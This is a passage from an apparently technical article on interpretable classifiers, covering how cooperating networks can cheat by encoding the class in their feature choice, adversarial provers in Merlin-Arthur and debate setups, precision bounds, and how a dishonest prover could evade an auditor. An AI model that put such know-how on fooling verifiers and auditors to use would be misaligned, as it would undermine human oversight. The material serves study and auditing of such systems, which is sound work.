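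where a switch is a place where the selection starts or stops. The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favours phrases over scattered words. Nobody tells the networks which words to select.

In about 1,000 of the reviews, annotators had marked which aspect of the beer each sentence describes. When the networks predicted the rating for appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A baseline that used a neural network's attention weights scored 81% for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate.

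This test checks only whether the words come from a sentence on the right topic. The encoder's accuracy is the evidence that the words are informative, since it seems impossible to predict a rating from a few words that don't reveal it.

### How the two networks can cheat

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, show that this inference fails. The generator sees the whole text, so it can work out the class and signal it through its choice of words. For example, it could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, or a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. The encoder would then always be right, but it would be relying on a single word or punctuation mark that explains nothing.

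Their experiments include partial cases of this. One reviewer complains that a beer "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water". A cooperative pair, whose generator also received a predicted class, selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with images of boats and islands. Suppose that half of the images show a boat and half an island, and that all of them also show sea and sky. Merlin selects the sea if there is a boat and the sky if there is an island. Arthur soon learns to answer "boat" to sea and "island" to sky, and he is always right. Yet

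P( boat | the image contains sea ) = 1/2, while P( boat | Merlin selected the sea ) = 1.

Precision depends on the probability on the left, and Arthur's accuracy depends on the probability on the right. Knowing that the sea is present leaves one bit of uncertainty about the class, but knowing that Merlin chose it leaves none, so all of the information about the class comes from his choice.

Some of this cheating can be measured even if Arthur makes mistakes. By Fano's inequality, an error rate of 5% with two classes means that at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the class remain after Merlin's choice. If the feature alone leaves one bit of uncertainty, Merlin's choice must supply at least 0.71 bits. Wäldchen and colleagues call this quantity cooperative information and found it in networks trained on handwritten digits without an opponent. Nobody designed those networks to cheat, but training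 rewards accuracy, and using the choice of feature as a code for the class is an easy way to achieve it.

### A selector that argues for the wrong class

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) add an opponent in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*. For the class "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews. A second selector picks words from negative reviews and is trained to make them look as if they came from positive ones. A third network, the discriminator, receives only the selected words and is trained to identify which selector chose them. The class "negative" has its own set of three networks.

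Their theorem describes what the selectors do if everyone plays optimally. Let Pᵢ be the share of positive reviews that contain word i, and Qᵢ the share of negative reviews that do. If the helpful selector shows word i in a share pᵢ of positive reviews, the deceptive selector's best response is to show it in a share

qᵢ = min(pᵢ, Qᵢ)

of negative reviews. It copies the helpful selector until it runs out of reviews that contain the word. Suppose 95% of all reviews contain a comma, whatever their class, while "excellent" occurs in 30% of positive and 5% of negative reviews. If the helpful selector always shows the comma, the deceptive one can match it exactly, and the discriminator has to guess. If the helpful selector always shows "excellent", the deceptive one can do so in only 5% of its reviews. With equally many reviews of each kind, the word then comes from a positive review with probability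 0.30/0.35, or 86%.

The helpful selector therefore does best by choosing words that are more common in its own class. Under further technical assumptions, Chang and colleagues prove that it picks the set of such words that maximizes a one-class version of mutual information.

The theorem treats a review as an unordered collection of words. It assumes that the words occur independently of each other within each class, and that the selectors choose each word independently. This excludes phrases such as "not good", where one word reverses the meaning of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues add that if features were independent, one could simply model the distribution. They also object that the theorem does not quantify how informative the features are when the players play less than optimally, as they will on complicated data.

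The experiments dropped the restriction to independent words and used networks that read words in context. The table shows what share of the selected words lay in the passages that were marked as relevant. The methods selected about 20% of each Amazon review and about 10% of each beer review:

| Reviews | With a deceptive selector | Helpful selector only | Selectors trained for a fixed classifier |
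|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, books | 68.7% | 55.1% | 64.5% |
| Amazon, electronics | 70.0% | 49.7% | 64.1% |
| Beer, appearance | 76.2% | 72.0% | 64.2% |
| Beer, aroma | 50.3% | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| Beer, palate | 56.6% | 53.1% | 33.0% |

The deceptive selector helped in every row except aroma. Chang and colleagues suggest that passages about aroma often mix praise and criticism, while their method looks for only one of the two. The method therefore sometimes filled its word quota with words of the desired sentiment from passages about other aspects.

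They also showed people only the selected words and asked them to guess the sentiment and, for beer and hotels, the aspect. Their method did best in almost all of these tests, including those where the selector's task was to mislead. For one beer rated well for appearance, the helpful selection was "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". The deceptive one was "really light body like water", which comes from a remark about how the beer feels in the mouth.

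### Who should choose a strategy first?

A game with an opponent may settle into a bad outcome, so Anil and colleagues studied the equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing its strategy alone. They use a single prover that always argues for "yes". It is helpful when the correct answer is "yes" and deceptive when it is "no". The results depend on who commits to a strategy first, and on whether the verifier already knows the particular question when it does so:

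| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, before it knows the question | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both at once, before the question | yes | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover first, then verifier, then the question | no | no | the prover's messages carry no information |
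| Verifier already knows the question | no | no | the verifier gives a fixed answer without checking anything |

If the prover commits first, it does better to keep the verifier at even odds than to send informative messages, because the verifier can learn from those to recognise every "no". If the verifier commits first, it has to prepare for every message the prover might send. An auditor should therefore test a verifier by freezing it and then searching for messages that fool it. Anil and colleagues did this on two algorithmic tasks. Verifiers trained in their game resisted deception, while those trained with a purely cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

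The theorems assume that a complete and sound protocol exists. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that there is often no such protocol if the features have to be small, since a few pixels may not be enough to identify a digit. In the general game, the verifier also sees the whole input, and the message can be any list of numbers, such as the coordinates of an object, so it need not be a feature that explains the decision. In practice, a prover that argues for a randomly chosen class also supports the right one only a tenth of the time when there are ten classes.

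### The Merlin-Arthur classifier

Wäldchen and colleagues use separate provers and let a single Arthur handle all classes. Merlin and Morgana both see the whole input. Merlin selects a feature that should lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana selects one that should lead him to a wrong class. Arthur isn't told who sent the feature. He gives a probability to each class and to the answer "don't know", which he needs because many features are ambiguous. If he had to name a class whenever he saw the sea, Morgana could always show him the sea from an image of another class.

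In the image version, each prover may select at most k pixels. All other pixels get a fixed or random value, as in the crude methods for filling in missing features. Those methods can mislead an ordinary classifier trained only on complete images, but Arthur learns from masked images.

Write A_c for the probability that Arthur gives to the true class and A₀ for the probability of "don't know". The losses are

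L_Merlin = −log A_c, and L_Morgana = −log(A₀ + A_c).

With Merlin's feature, only the right class counts as a success. With Morgana's, "don't know" is just as good. Merlin tries to make L_Merlin small, and Morgana tries to make L_Morgana large. Arthur minimises the average over all inputs of

L = (1 − γ) · L_Merlin + γ · L_Morgana.

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much soundness matters compared with completeness. In the experiments it was above 0.5, and the boats and islands show why. Suppose Merlin shows the sea in every boat image and Morgana shows it in every island image. If Arthur answers "boat" with probability b and otherwise "don't know", his average loss on the sea is proportional to

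−(1 − γ) · log b − γ · log(1 − b),

which is smallest at b = 1 − γ. With γ = 0.75 he answers "boat" with probability 0.25, so "don't know" is his most likely answer. With γ = 0.25 he would still mostly say "boat", and the code would survive.

Arthur first learns to classify complete images. The main training then repeats these steps:

1. Merlin and Morgana each select a feature from a training image.
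2. Arthur adjusts his weights to lower L on the two masked images.
3. If the provers are neural networks, Merlin adjusts his weights to lower L_Merlin, and Morgana adjusts hers to raise L_Morgana.
4. After a pass through the data, Arthur trains on the complete images again.

Arthur is a neural network, but the provers can take different forms. One is an optimiser that starts from scratch on every image. It gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, improves these numbers in up to 200 steps and keeps the k pixels with the highest numbers. An optimiser in Merlin's role needs the true class to compute its loss, so for a new image someone first has to supply a prediction. Another is a U-Net, a type of network developed to divide images into regions, which learns to produce the whole selection at once. For small tables, a computer can try every selection, since a record with 14 features has only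 3,432 sets of seven.

A U-Net is a risky choice for Morgana. If Arthur becomes hard to fool, the network has little to learn from and its training diverges. If Arthur then develops a new weakness, the network takes a while to recover, whereas an optimiser finds the weakness at once. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also tried a hybrid, with a U-Net as Merlin and an optimiser as Morgana.

Games between networks are generally hard to train. If k is too small for any perfect strategy, Arthur has to trade completeness against soundness, and during training the players moved back and forth along this trade-off. Training was more stable with larger features and with more weight on soundness. However, the players don't need to reach an equilibrium. One can stop training at any point, measure completeness and soundness on test data, and use them to bound average precision, given assumptions about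 the data and about Morgana's strength.

### How Morgana breaks the code

Suppose Merlin and Arthur have settled on "sea" for boats and "sky" for islands when Morgana joins the game. Wäldchen and colleagues describe four stages:

1. Morgana shows Arthur the sky from a boat image, and he answers "island". She can do the same with the sea from an island image. Completeness is 100%, but soundness is 0%.
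2. Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Morgana can no longer fool him.
3. He can't tell who sent a feature, so he also answers "don't know" when Merlin sends the sea or the sky. Soundness is now 100%, but completeness is 0%.
4. Merlin switches to showing the boat or the island itself. Morgana can't find an island in a boat image, so Arthur can safely trust these features, and both rates are 100%.

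Morgana makes a feature useless to Merlin if it is also easy to find in the other class. She doesn't have to estimate how often the feature appears there, and neither Merlin nor Arthur needs a model of how images normally look.

Morgana can also expose mistakes that involve no secret code. If Arthur accepts water as evidence of a ship, as in an example from Wäldchen, a generative model can hide the mistake by adding water around every ship. Morgana can expose it by showing Arthur water from images without ships, provided the test data contain some. An auditor can take over her role and try to fool a company's Arthur directly.

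### Showing the rest of the input to a second classifier

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the 2019 paper that described the cheating problem, proposed another remedy. The generator passes the selected words to one classifier and the remaining words to a second. It is trained to help the first and to leave the second with as little information as possible. This prevents the simple code for boats and islands, because if the generator selects only the sea, the second classifier still receives the boat.

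Training also encourages the generator to select everything informative. If a review contains five complaints, any complaint the generator leaves out helps the second classifier, whereas Merlin can stop as soon as he has convinced Arthur. The generator's completeness is an advantage for users who want all the evidence.

But success in this game does not prove that the selected words are informative. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with four film reviews, in which the generator uses the word "The" as a secret sign for "not". One can write such an example as follows:

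| Review | Class | Selected words | Remaining words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | positive | good | The film was |
| The film was not bad | positive | The … bad | film was not |
| The film was bad | negative | bad | The film was |
| The film was not good | negative | The … good | film was not |

The first classifier is always right, since each selection appears next to only one class in the table. The second can do no better than chance, because each set of remaining words appears once with each class. Yet every selection has a precision of 1/2. For example, "good" occurs in one positive and one negative review.

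Morgana could break this code on all four reviews, because each contains a selection that stands for the wrong class. From "The film was not good", for example, she can show "good", and Arthur wrongly answers "positive". A proof has to exclude such cases, although Wäldchen and colleagues do not claim that they are likely in practice. They note that the selected words still overlap with informative phrases, such as "not good", so a more careful definition of the goal might make this design work.

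### Letting Arthur see both features at once

In a debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, Arthur hears both sides before he decides. This seems fairer to him because he has more information, but it also allows a new kind of cheating, since he always sees Merlin's feature.

The counterexample of Wäldchen and colleagues uses pairs of neighbouring numbers, with the odd number always in first place. Class A contains the pairs whose even number is larger, and class B those whose odd number is larger. With four pairs in each class, they form a chain:

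(1,2) – (3,2) – (3,4) – (5,4) – (5,6) – (7,6) – (7,8) – (9,8).

The classes alternate along the chain, beginning with A, and each pair shares one number with each of its neighbours. Each number from 2 to 8 therefore occurs once in each class, so its precision is 1/2. Only 1 and 9, at the ends, identify the class, and they matter less in a longer chain.

Merlin always shows the smaller number. If Arthur sees only one number, he assumes that it is the smaller one, and if he sees two, he knows the whole pair. Take (3,4), which belongs to class A. Merlin shows 3, and Morgana has three options:

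- She shows nothing, or 3 as well. Arthur sees only 3, takes it for the smaller number and correctly infers (3,4).
- She shows 4. Arthur now sees both numbers, and again he infers (3,4).

Morgana cannot mislead Arthur on this pair or any other. The debate has a perfect success rate, even though Merlin's features are uninformative for every pair except (1,2).

In the Merlin-Arthur classifier, Arthur has to judge Morgana's feature on its own. She shows only the 4 from (3,4). Arthur takes it for the smaller number, infers (5,4) and wrongly answers "class B". The same trick works on all eight pairs except (9,8). A bound for debate would therefore need extra conditions on the data or on Arthur's strategy. Judging each feature separately does not stop every uninformative code either, so the bound for the Merlin-Arthur classifier also depends on the asymmetric feature correlation κ.

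## What precision does the Merlin-Arthur classifier guarantee, and under which assumptions?

Wäldchen and colleagues prove two theorems that derive precision guarantees from completeness and soundness. The first requires a perfect Morgana and leaves out part of the data. The second allows weaker players and covers all the data, but it depends on two constants, κ and α, that are usually unknown. Both theorems assume that there are two classes and that every input belongs to exactly one. Real data can violate the second assumption slightly. In the census data, 0.6% of records have the same entries as another record but a different income class.

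### A perfect Morgana

Morgana is perfect if she makes Arthur name the wrong class whenever the input contains a feature that would do so. Arthur fails on an input if Merlin's feature doesn't lead him to the right class, or if Morgana's feature leads him to the wrong one. Fix Merlin's strategy M, and let ε be the share of inputs on which the best possible Arthur fails against a perfect Morgana. The first theorem states that some set of inputs D′, with a probability of at least 1 − ε, satisfies

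for all x and y in D′: if M(y) ⊆ x, then c(x) = c(y).

Within D′, Merlin's features determine the class, so their average precision is 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Let D′ be the set of all inputs on which Arthur does not fail. Suppose D′ contains x and y from different classes, and x contains Merlin's feature M(y). Arthur names y's class when he sees M(y), so Morgana could show him M(y) from x and make him name the wrong class. Arthur would then fail on x, which contradicts x being in D′.

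The argument doesn't require independent features or a clever Merlin. It also holds for any Arthur, not just the best one, so an auditor can test the particular Arthur in use. For small tables, a computer can play a perfect Morgana by trying every selection. If Arthur fails on 6% of the records, Merlin's features determine the class on the other 94%.

However, nobody can tell whether a new input belongs to D′ without knowing its true class. The theorem also removes exactly the inputs that would count against a feature, much as constraints remove counterexamples to a logical explanation, and the same calculation limits the damage. If Merlin selects z from an input in D′, every input that contains z but belongs to the other class lies outside D′. On the whole data, therefore,

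precision of z ≥ 1 − ε / P(z ⊆ x).

As with learned constraints, this guarantees nothing if z is rare.

### One fish or many fruit

It would be simpler if average precision were at least 1 − ε on the whole data. Wäldchen and colleagues show with a set of 14 images that this is false:

| Class | Six images | One image |
|---|---|---|
| One fish or many fruit | a different fish in each | all six fruit |
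| One fruit or many fish | a different fruit in each | all six fish |

Merlin shows a fish from images in the first class and a fruit from images in the second whenever he can. Arthur chooses the first class when he sees a fish and the second when he sees a fruit. They fail only on the two crowded images. The image with six fruit, for example, belongs to the first class, but Merlin has only fruit to show from it. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the same two images. Completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or about 86%, and ε is 2/14 = 1/7.

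Yet each particular fish appears in one image of each class, so its precision is 1/2 and it carries no information about the class. With 99 fish and 99 fruit instead of six of each, completeness and soundness would both be 99%, and the precision would still be 1/2.

Containing some fish is informative, since six of the seven images with a fish belong to the first class. But Merlin's feature is one particular fish. The fish are spread over six images in the first class and all crowded into a single image in the second, so Morgana can rarely exploit them. If we leave out the two crowded images, as the theorem does, each fish occurs in only one class and therefore determines the class.

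### Asymmetric feature correlation

The constant κ measures how unevenly a set of features can be bunched together in the two classes. Take any set F of features, and let F* be all the inputs that contain at least one of them. Write l for one class and l′ for the other, and P_l for the probability among inputs of class l. For each feature z in F, compute

κ_l(z, F) = P_l′( z ⊆ x | x ∈ F* ) / P_l( z ⊆ x | x ∈ F* ).

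If all the features in F occur together in class l′, the numerator is 1 for each of them. If no two of them ever occur together in class l, the denominator is small. An input may contain several features from F, so the definition picks the one with the largest ratio and averages over the inputs of class l in F*. The asymmetric feature correlation κ is the largest average that any class l and any set F can produce:

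κ = max over l and F of the average, over y in F* of class l, of max { κ_l(z, F) : z ∈ F, z ⊆ y }.

For the fish, let l be the class "one fish or many fruit". Six of its images contain a fish, and each fish occurs in one of the six, so the denominator is 1/6. In the other class, only one image contains any fish, and it contains all of them, so the numerator is 1 and the ratio is 6 for every fish.

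No other set of features gives a higher value, because κ cannot exceed the largest number of features in a single input, which is 6 here. If any feature occurs in both classes, κ is at least 1, because both probabilities are 1 for a set containing only that feature.

### The bound for imperfect players

Morgana cannot search every selection of pixels in an image. The second theorem therefore only compares her with Merlin. Let F_l be the features with which Merlin convinces Arthur of class l on inputs from that class, and let F_l* be all inputs, from either class, that contain such a feature. The relative success rate is

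α = min over l of P_l′( Morgana convinces Arthur of l | x ∈ F_l* ) / P_l( Merlin convinces Arthur of l | x ∈ F_l* ).

Morgana is free to use other features, but the comparison covers only inputs on which one of Merlin's features would work.

Let ε_c be the completeness error, the share of inputs on which Arthur doesn't name the right class from Merlin's feature. Let ε_s be the soundness error, the share on which Morgana makes him name the wrong one. Both rates refer to the class in which they are worse. Let B be the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one. Then

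average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / ( 1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B ).

The proof is easiest to follow for classes of equal size, with the fish as an example:

1. Compare how common F_l as a whole is in the two classes. At least a share 1 − ε_c of class l contains one of these features. If Morgana finds every such feature in the other class, at most a share ε_s of that class contains one. For a weaker Morgana, the definition of α implies that the second share divided by the first is at most ε_s / (α(1 − ε_c)). For the fish, this is (1/7)/(6/7) = 1/6.
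2. Now take single features. Let r be the probability of a feature in the wrong class divided by its probability in the right one. By the definition of κ, the average of r is at most κ times the ratio for the whole set, so it is at most R = κε_s / (α(1 − ε_c)). For the fish, R = 6 · 1/6 = 1.
3. An input that contains a feature with ratio r belongs to the wrong class with probability r/(1 + r). This function is concave, so its average is at most R/(1 + R). For the fish, this is 1/2.
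4. Merlin fails on up to a share ε_c of the inputs, and the proof counts the precision there as zero. The total shortfall is therefore at most ε_c + R/(1 + R), which is the bound for B = 1.

In the fish and fruit example, the guaranteed precision is 1 − 1/7 − 1/2 = 0.36, and the true precision is 0.5. With 99 of each, the bound rises to 0.49, so there is little room to improve it on data like these.

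The bound can also be far too low. An example uses the first six pairs of the number chain on which the debate failed: (1,2), (3,2), (3,4), (5,4), (5,6) and (7,6), which alternate between class A and class B. If Arthur answers "A" to 2 and 3, "B" to 5 and 6, and "don't know" to the rest, Merlin can convince him of the right class on every pair except (3,2) and (5,6), and Morgana can fool him only on those two. Both error rates are 1/3 and κ is 2, so the bound is 1/6, although Merlin's numbers have a precision of 1/2. The bound is loose here but doesn't mislead, because a precision of 1/2 is also worthless.

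### What the bound gives in numbers

Suppose an auditor measures a completeness error of 5% and a soundness error of 2%, and that α = B = 1:

| κ | Average precision at least | Information at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0 |

The second column depends only on κ/α, so κ = 1 with α = 0.1 has the same effect as κ = 10 with α = 1.

The third column uses the entropy H(p) of two classes with shares p and 1 − p. Because H is concave, the average uncertainty remaining after Merlin's feature is at most H at the average precision. With equally common classes, the initial uncertainty is one bit, so the feature supplies at least 1 − H(0.93) bits in the first row. In the last row, the lower bound of 0.27 allows completely uninformative features, since their precision is 1/2. With these two error rates, this happens once κ reaches about 39.

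An average can hide bad features. Markov's inequality turns it into a claim about single ones: if the average precision is p, the share of inputs for which Merlin's feature has a precision above δ is at least

1 − (1 − p)/(1 − δ).

At p = 0.93, at least 65% of the features exceed 0.8, and at least 29% exceed 0.9. The inequality gives no guarantee for a threshold of 0.95. To ensure that 95% of the features exceed 0.95, the average precision would have to be 0.9975. The inequality also doesn't identify which features exceed a threshold, so a person looking at a single explanation cannot tell whether its feature does. A relevant set, by contrast, has to reach its threshold for the specific instance being explained.

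Unequal classes raise the average precision needed to guarantee that features carry information, even when they barely lower the bound. If 90% of the inputs belong to one class, B is 9, and for κ = 10 the bound falls only from 0.78 to 0.74. On such data, features that carry no information already have an average precision of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Since the initial uncertainty about the class is only H(0.9), the average precision has to exceed 0.9 before the theorem guarantees any information.

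The same problem arises when there are many classes. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to each class against all the others combined. With 1,000 equally common classes, the average precision for each of these comparisons would have to exceed 0.999. They also note that separate guarantees for each class do not imply a guarantee for the final choice among all classes.

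### How large can κ be?

The only general upper limit on κ is the number of features that one input can contain, so the limit depends heavily on what Merlin may send. If he must choose a 3×3 block of pixels from an MNIST digit, there are 26 · 26 = 676 blocks, so κ is at most 676. If he may choose any ten of the 784 pixels, the limit rises to about 2 · 10²².

Even κ = 676 is too large for the error rates above, because the bound drops to 0.02. To guarantee an average precision of 0.9 with a completeness error of 5%, κε_s/α must be at most 0.05. For κ = 676 and α = 1, this means Morgana can succeed on at most about one image in 13,500, and the MNIST test set has only 10,000 images.

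κ can come close to its upper limit. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, one class contains every image with exactly m red pixels out of d, and the other contains only the image in which all pixels are red. Each set of m red pixels appears in one image of each class. The all-red image contains all of these sets, while each image in the first class contains just one, so κ equals the number of ways to choose m pixels from d, which is 184,756 for d = 20 and m = 10.

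Turan and colleagues let Merlin select concepts instead of pixels, and they state that κ is at most the number of active concepts in an input. This holds if each feature is a single concept, but their Merlin sends several at once, so the bound has to count combinations of concepts. In the red-pixel example, if each pixel is a concept, no image has more than 20 active concepts, but κ is 184,756.

In practice, κ may be much smaller than its upper limit. Any particular set of features, such as the six fish, gives only a lower bound on κ. Proving an upper bound would require considering every possible set. Wäldchen and colleagues assume in their experiments that κ and α are modest constants, but acknowledge that they cannot currently confirm this for κ. Turan and colleagues agree that neither constant can in general be estimated from data.

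Wäldchen and colleagues give two reasons why a large κ might do little harm. First, Merlin and Arthur learn their strategy from training data, but it must also work on test data, where a code that relies on an intricate set of pixels from the training images would probably fail. Second, such a code may be too hard to find. The first reason is weaker for a simple rule like "show a fish", which would easily carry over to new images.

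### Is Morgana as strong as Merlin?

A low soundness error can mean either that few inputs contain features that would fool Arthur or that Morgana failed to find those features. Suppose 10% of the inputs in each class contain a feature that Merlin uses to convince Arthur of the other class. Morgana finds such a feature in only a fifth of them, so the measured soundness error is 2%. If Merlin always succeeds where he can, α is 0.2. With κ = 1 and a completeness error of 5%, the guaranteed precision is 0.85. An auditor who assumes that α = 1 would report 0.93.

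Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be large on realistic data if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's, for example because she gets more search steps or more starting points. What could still go wrong is that the same feature is easy to find in one class and hard to find in the other. They construct an extreme case:

- In the first class, every image has exactly k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s.
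- For each of these images, the second class has an image with no zeros at all that contains the same k pixel values.

Merlin shows all the non-zero pixels of an image from the first class, and any k + 1 pixels of an image from the second. Arthur checks whether the values add up to s or whether there are k + 1 of them, and otherwise answers "don't know". He always classifies the image correctly from Merlin's features. Merlin only has to leave out the zeros, but to fool Arthur on an image from the second class, Morgana has to find k pixels whose values add up to s. Her task is a version of the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

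If Morgana gives up, the measured soundness is perfect. But the features from the first class occur once in each class, so their precision is 1/2. The features from the second class have a precision of 1, so the average precision is 0.75, not the 1 we would infer from the two measured rates.

α has a useful guaranteed minimum when there are few features. If an input contains at most K features and Morgana tries n different ones at random, she finds a convincing feature, if one exists, with probability at least n/K, so α is at least n/K. (The paper prints the fraction upside down.) For a record with 3,432 possible selections, 344 attempts ensure that α is at least 0.1. For arbitrary sets of pixels, the minimum is practically zero.

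In an audit, the company supplies Merlin and the auditor supplies Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues point out, for hiring decisions, that the guarantee then depends on whether the auditor can search as well as the company. More computing power helps, since every deception the auditor finds is real and a longer search can only reveal more. Turan and colleagues give Merlin and Morgana networks of the same design, but regard this only as heuristic evidence that α is not tiny. They interpret their soundness figures as robustness only to the Morgana they trained.

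### Finite and biased test data

The two error rates are ordinary proportions, so a moderate number of test inputs is enough to estimate them. Suppose the test data contain N random inputs from each class that played no part in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, with a probability of at least 1 − η, none of the true error rates exceeds its measured value by more than

√( ln(4/η) / (2N) ).

The 4 appears because there are two rates in each of two classes. If the auditor measures errors of 5% and 2%, the guaranteed average precision with 95% confidence and α = B = 1 is as follows:

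| Test inputs per class | κ = 1 | κ = 10 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| unlimited | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Every test input is useful for this estimate, however rare Merlin's features are, which is not true of a direct count of precision. A large κ makes an accurate estimate harder to get, because it also multiplies the sampling error in the soundness rate.

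The test data may also come from a different distribution than the inputs of interest. To account for this, Wäldchen and colleagues add the total variation between the two distributions, measured within each class, to both error rates. A total variation of 0.01 lowers the guarantee for unlimited data from 0.93 to 0.91 at κ = 1, and from 0.78 to 0.70 at κ = 10. The bound for generative models divided the total variation by the probability of the partial input. This bound uses κ/α in place of that division, but the total variation is also unknown for photographs.

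A second result treats bias feature by feature. For a feature z, let d be the difference between its precision in the test distribution and its precision in the real world. If p is the lower bound on average precision in the test distribution, then for at least a fraction 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − δ) of inputs, Merlin's feature has a real-world precision of at least δ − d. (The published formula multiplies κ by α where the theorem divides, which is probably a misprint.) So if one of these features is uninformative in the real world, its precision in the test distribution must differ from its real-world precision.

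Wäldchen and colleagues give an example from PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs in which water strongly predicts boats. A person who sees Merlin select water can look for the gap in the collection, but can't detect it from the mathematics alone, because d is unknown.

### Is a large κ hard to exploit?

Wäldchen and colleagues conjectured that even where κ is large, Merlin would find it hard to exploit. Wäldchen's *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* examines this using a dishonest Merlin and Arthur, who want the average precision to be as low as possible while keeping the completeness and soundness errors within given limits. The paper represents the data as a network in which each feature, called a certificate, is linked to every input that contains it. Merlin picks one certificate for each input in the class, Arthur decides which certificates to accept, and Morgana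 is assumed to be perfect.

He shows that anyone who could always solve this problem could also solve a well-known hard one, the densest k-subgraph problem. In that problem, one has to choose k points of a graph so that as many lines as possible run between them. An example would be to choose ten people from a crowd with as many friendships among them as possible. The translation works as follows:

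1. Each point of the graph becomes an input outside the class.
2. Each line becomes two inputs in the class and two certificates. The honest certificate occurs only in these two inputs, so its precision is 1. The deceptive one also occurs in the two outside inputs that stand for the ends of the line, so its precision is 2/4.
3. The limit on the completeness error is so small that Arthur has to accept every certificate Merlin uses.
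4. The limit on the soundness error allows Morgana to fool Arthur on at most k outside inputs.

Each deceptive certificate makes Arthur vulnerable at the two points its line connects. Merlin therefore needs to find the k points with the most lines between them, which is the densest k-subgraph problem.

For example, take a graph with five points a, b, c, d and e and the lines ab, bc, ca, cd and de, and let k = 3. Of the 15 inputs, ten are in the class. If Merlin uses the deceptive certificates for the triangle a, b, c, they cover six of these ten inputs, and the average precision is 0.7. If he picks c, d and e instead, only two lines join these points, and the average precision is 0.8. The best choice is obvious with five points, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always find it for large graphs unless P = NP.

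A dishonest pair only needs a good choice, not the best one, and the evidence that good choices are hard to find is weaker. *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010) presents an algorithm for graphs with n points whose result is within a factor of about n^(1/4) of the optimum. The algorithm grew out of work on distinguishing a random graph from one that contains an unusually dense part. The Dense-vs-Random conjecture states that, for certain densities, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two. If the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor better than n^(1/4−ε) for any ε > 0.

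The translation produces m certificates, two for each line, and m is at most about n². Therefore, no efficient algorithm for Merlin can guarantee to come within a factor of m^(1/8−ε) of the largest possible shortfall in precision. According to *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016), researchers commonly believe that no efficient algorithm can achieve factors of this general kind, but at the time nobody had proved that it is NP-hard to come within even a constant factor.

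Wäldchen also considers the reverse problem, in which Merlin must keep the average precision below a given level while making Morgana succeed as rarely as possible, so that an auditor notices nothing. Under a stronger version of the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than m^(1/4−ε).

### Why the hardness result is not yet a guarantee

The factor m^(1/8) grows very slowly with the number of certificates m. It is 5.6 for a million certificates and 10 for 100 million. If the worst possible strategy has an average precision of 1/2, its shortfall is 0.5, and a strategy with a shortfall 10 times smaller still falls short by 0.05.

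An auditor can use completeness and soundness to calculate the precision of all accepted certificates taken together, such as 6/7 for "some fish". The worst possible shortfall in precision for single certificates can exceed the shortfall of the whole set by a factor of order m. With 50 million fish and 50 million fruit, the measured shortfall would be about 0.00000002, while the true one would be 0.5. A hardness factor of 10 closes very little of that gap.

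Wäldchen replies that the average precision doesn't have to match the measured value, as long as it stays well above 1/2. A shortfall of 0.05 would be harmless for most purposes. He concludes that Merlin's features will be "far from uninformative", but the theorem doesn't establish this. It only rules out an algorithm that succeeds on every possible dataset. On a particular dataset the deception may be easy, as it is with the fish and fruit, where the rule "show a fish if there is one" is easy to think of. Wäldchen stresses that he has proved only worst-case hardness, and notes that machine learning regularly succeeds at classification, which is also NP-hard in the worst case.

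Wäldchen suggests looking for an average-case result, for which the Dense-vs-Random conjecture seems well suited because it already concerns random graphs. Researchers study the densest k-subgraph problem on artificial graphs of this kind. *Planted Models for the Densest k-Subgraph Problem* (2020) describes models that pick k vertices in a host graph and replace the connections among them with denser ones. The models differ in whether the host graph and the dense part are random or arbitrary. To apply such a result to Merlin, one would also need to know how inputs and features are connected in real data, which Wäldchen names as a question for further research.

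### What an auditor still has to trust

An auditor of a Merlin-Arthur classifier has to trust that κ is small, that Morgana searches about as well as Merlin, and that the test data are representative, but does not have to trust a model of the data.

These three assumptions differ in what an auditor can do about them. A better search makes a low α less likely. More varied test data reduce the risk of bias but don't eliminate it. But κ depends on the data and the features that Merlin may use, so more testing doesn't lower it.

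Restricting the features limits κ. If Merlin has to choose one tile from a photograph divided into 7×7 tiles, each input contains 49 features, so κ is at most 49. Morgana can try all 49, so α is at least 1. With a completeness error of 5%, the theorem guarantees an average precision of 0.9 if Morgana succeeds on no more than about one image in 1,000. A few thousand test images from each class, without a single success for her, would be enough to establish that rate, provided the test data are representative. However, Arthur would have to recognise 95% of the images in each class from a single tile and almost never be fooled by a misleading one.

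## What have experiments with interactive classifiers shown?

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the Merlin-Arthur classifier on census records and handwritten digits. Later experiments used photographs and language models, for which the theorem's quantities are much harder to measure.

### Can Merlin hide discrimination?

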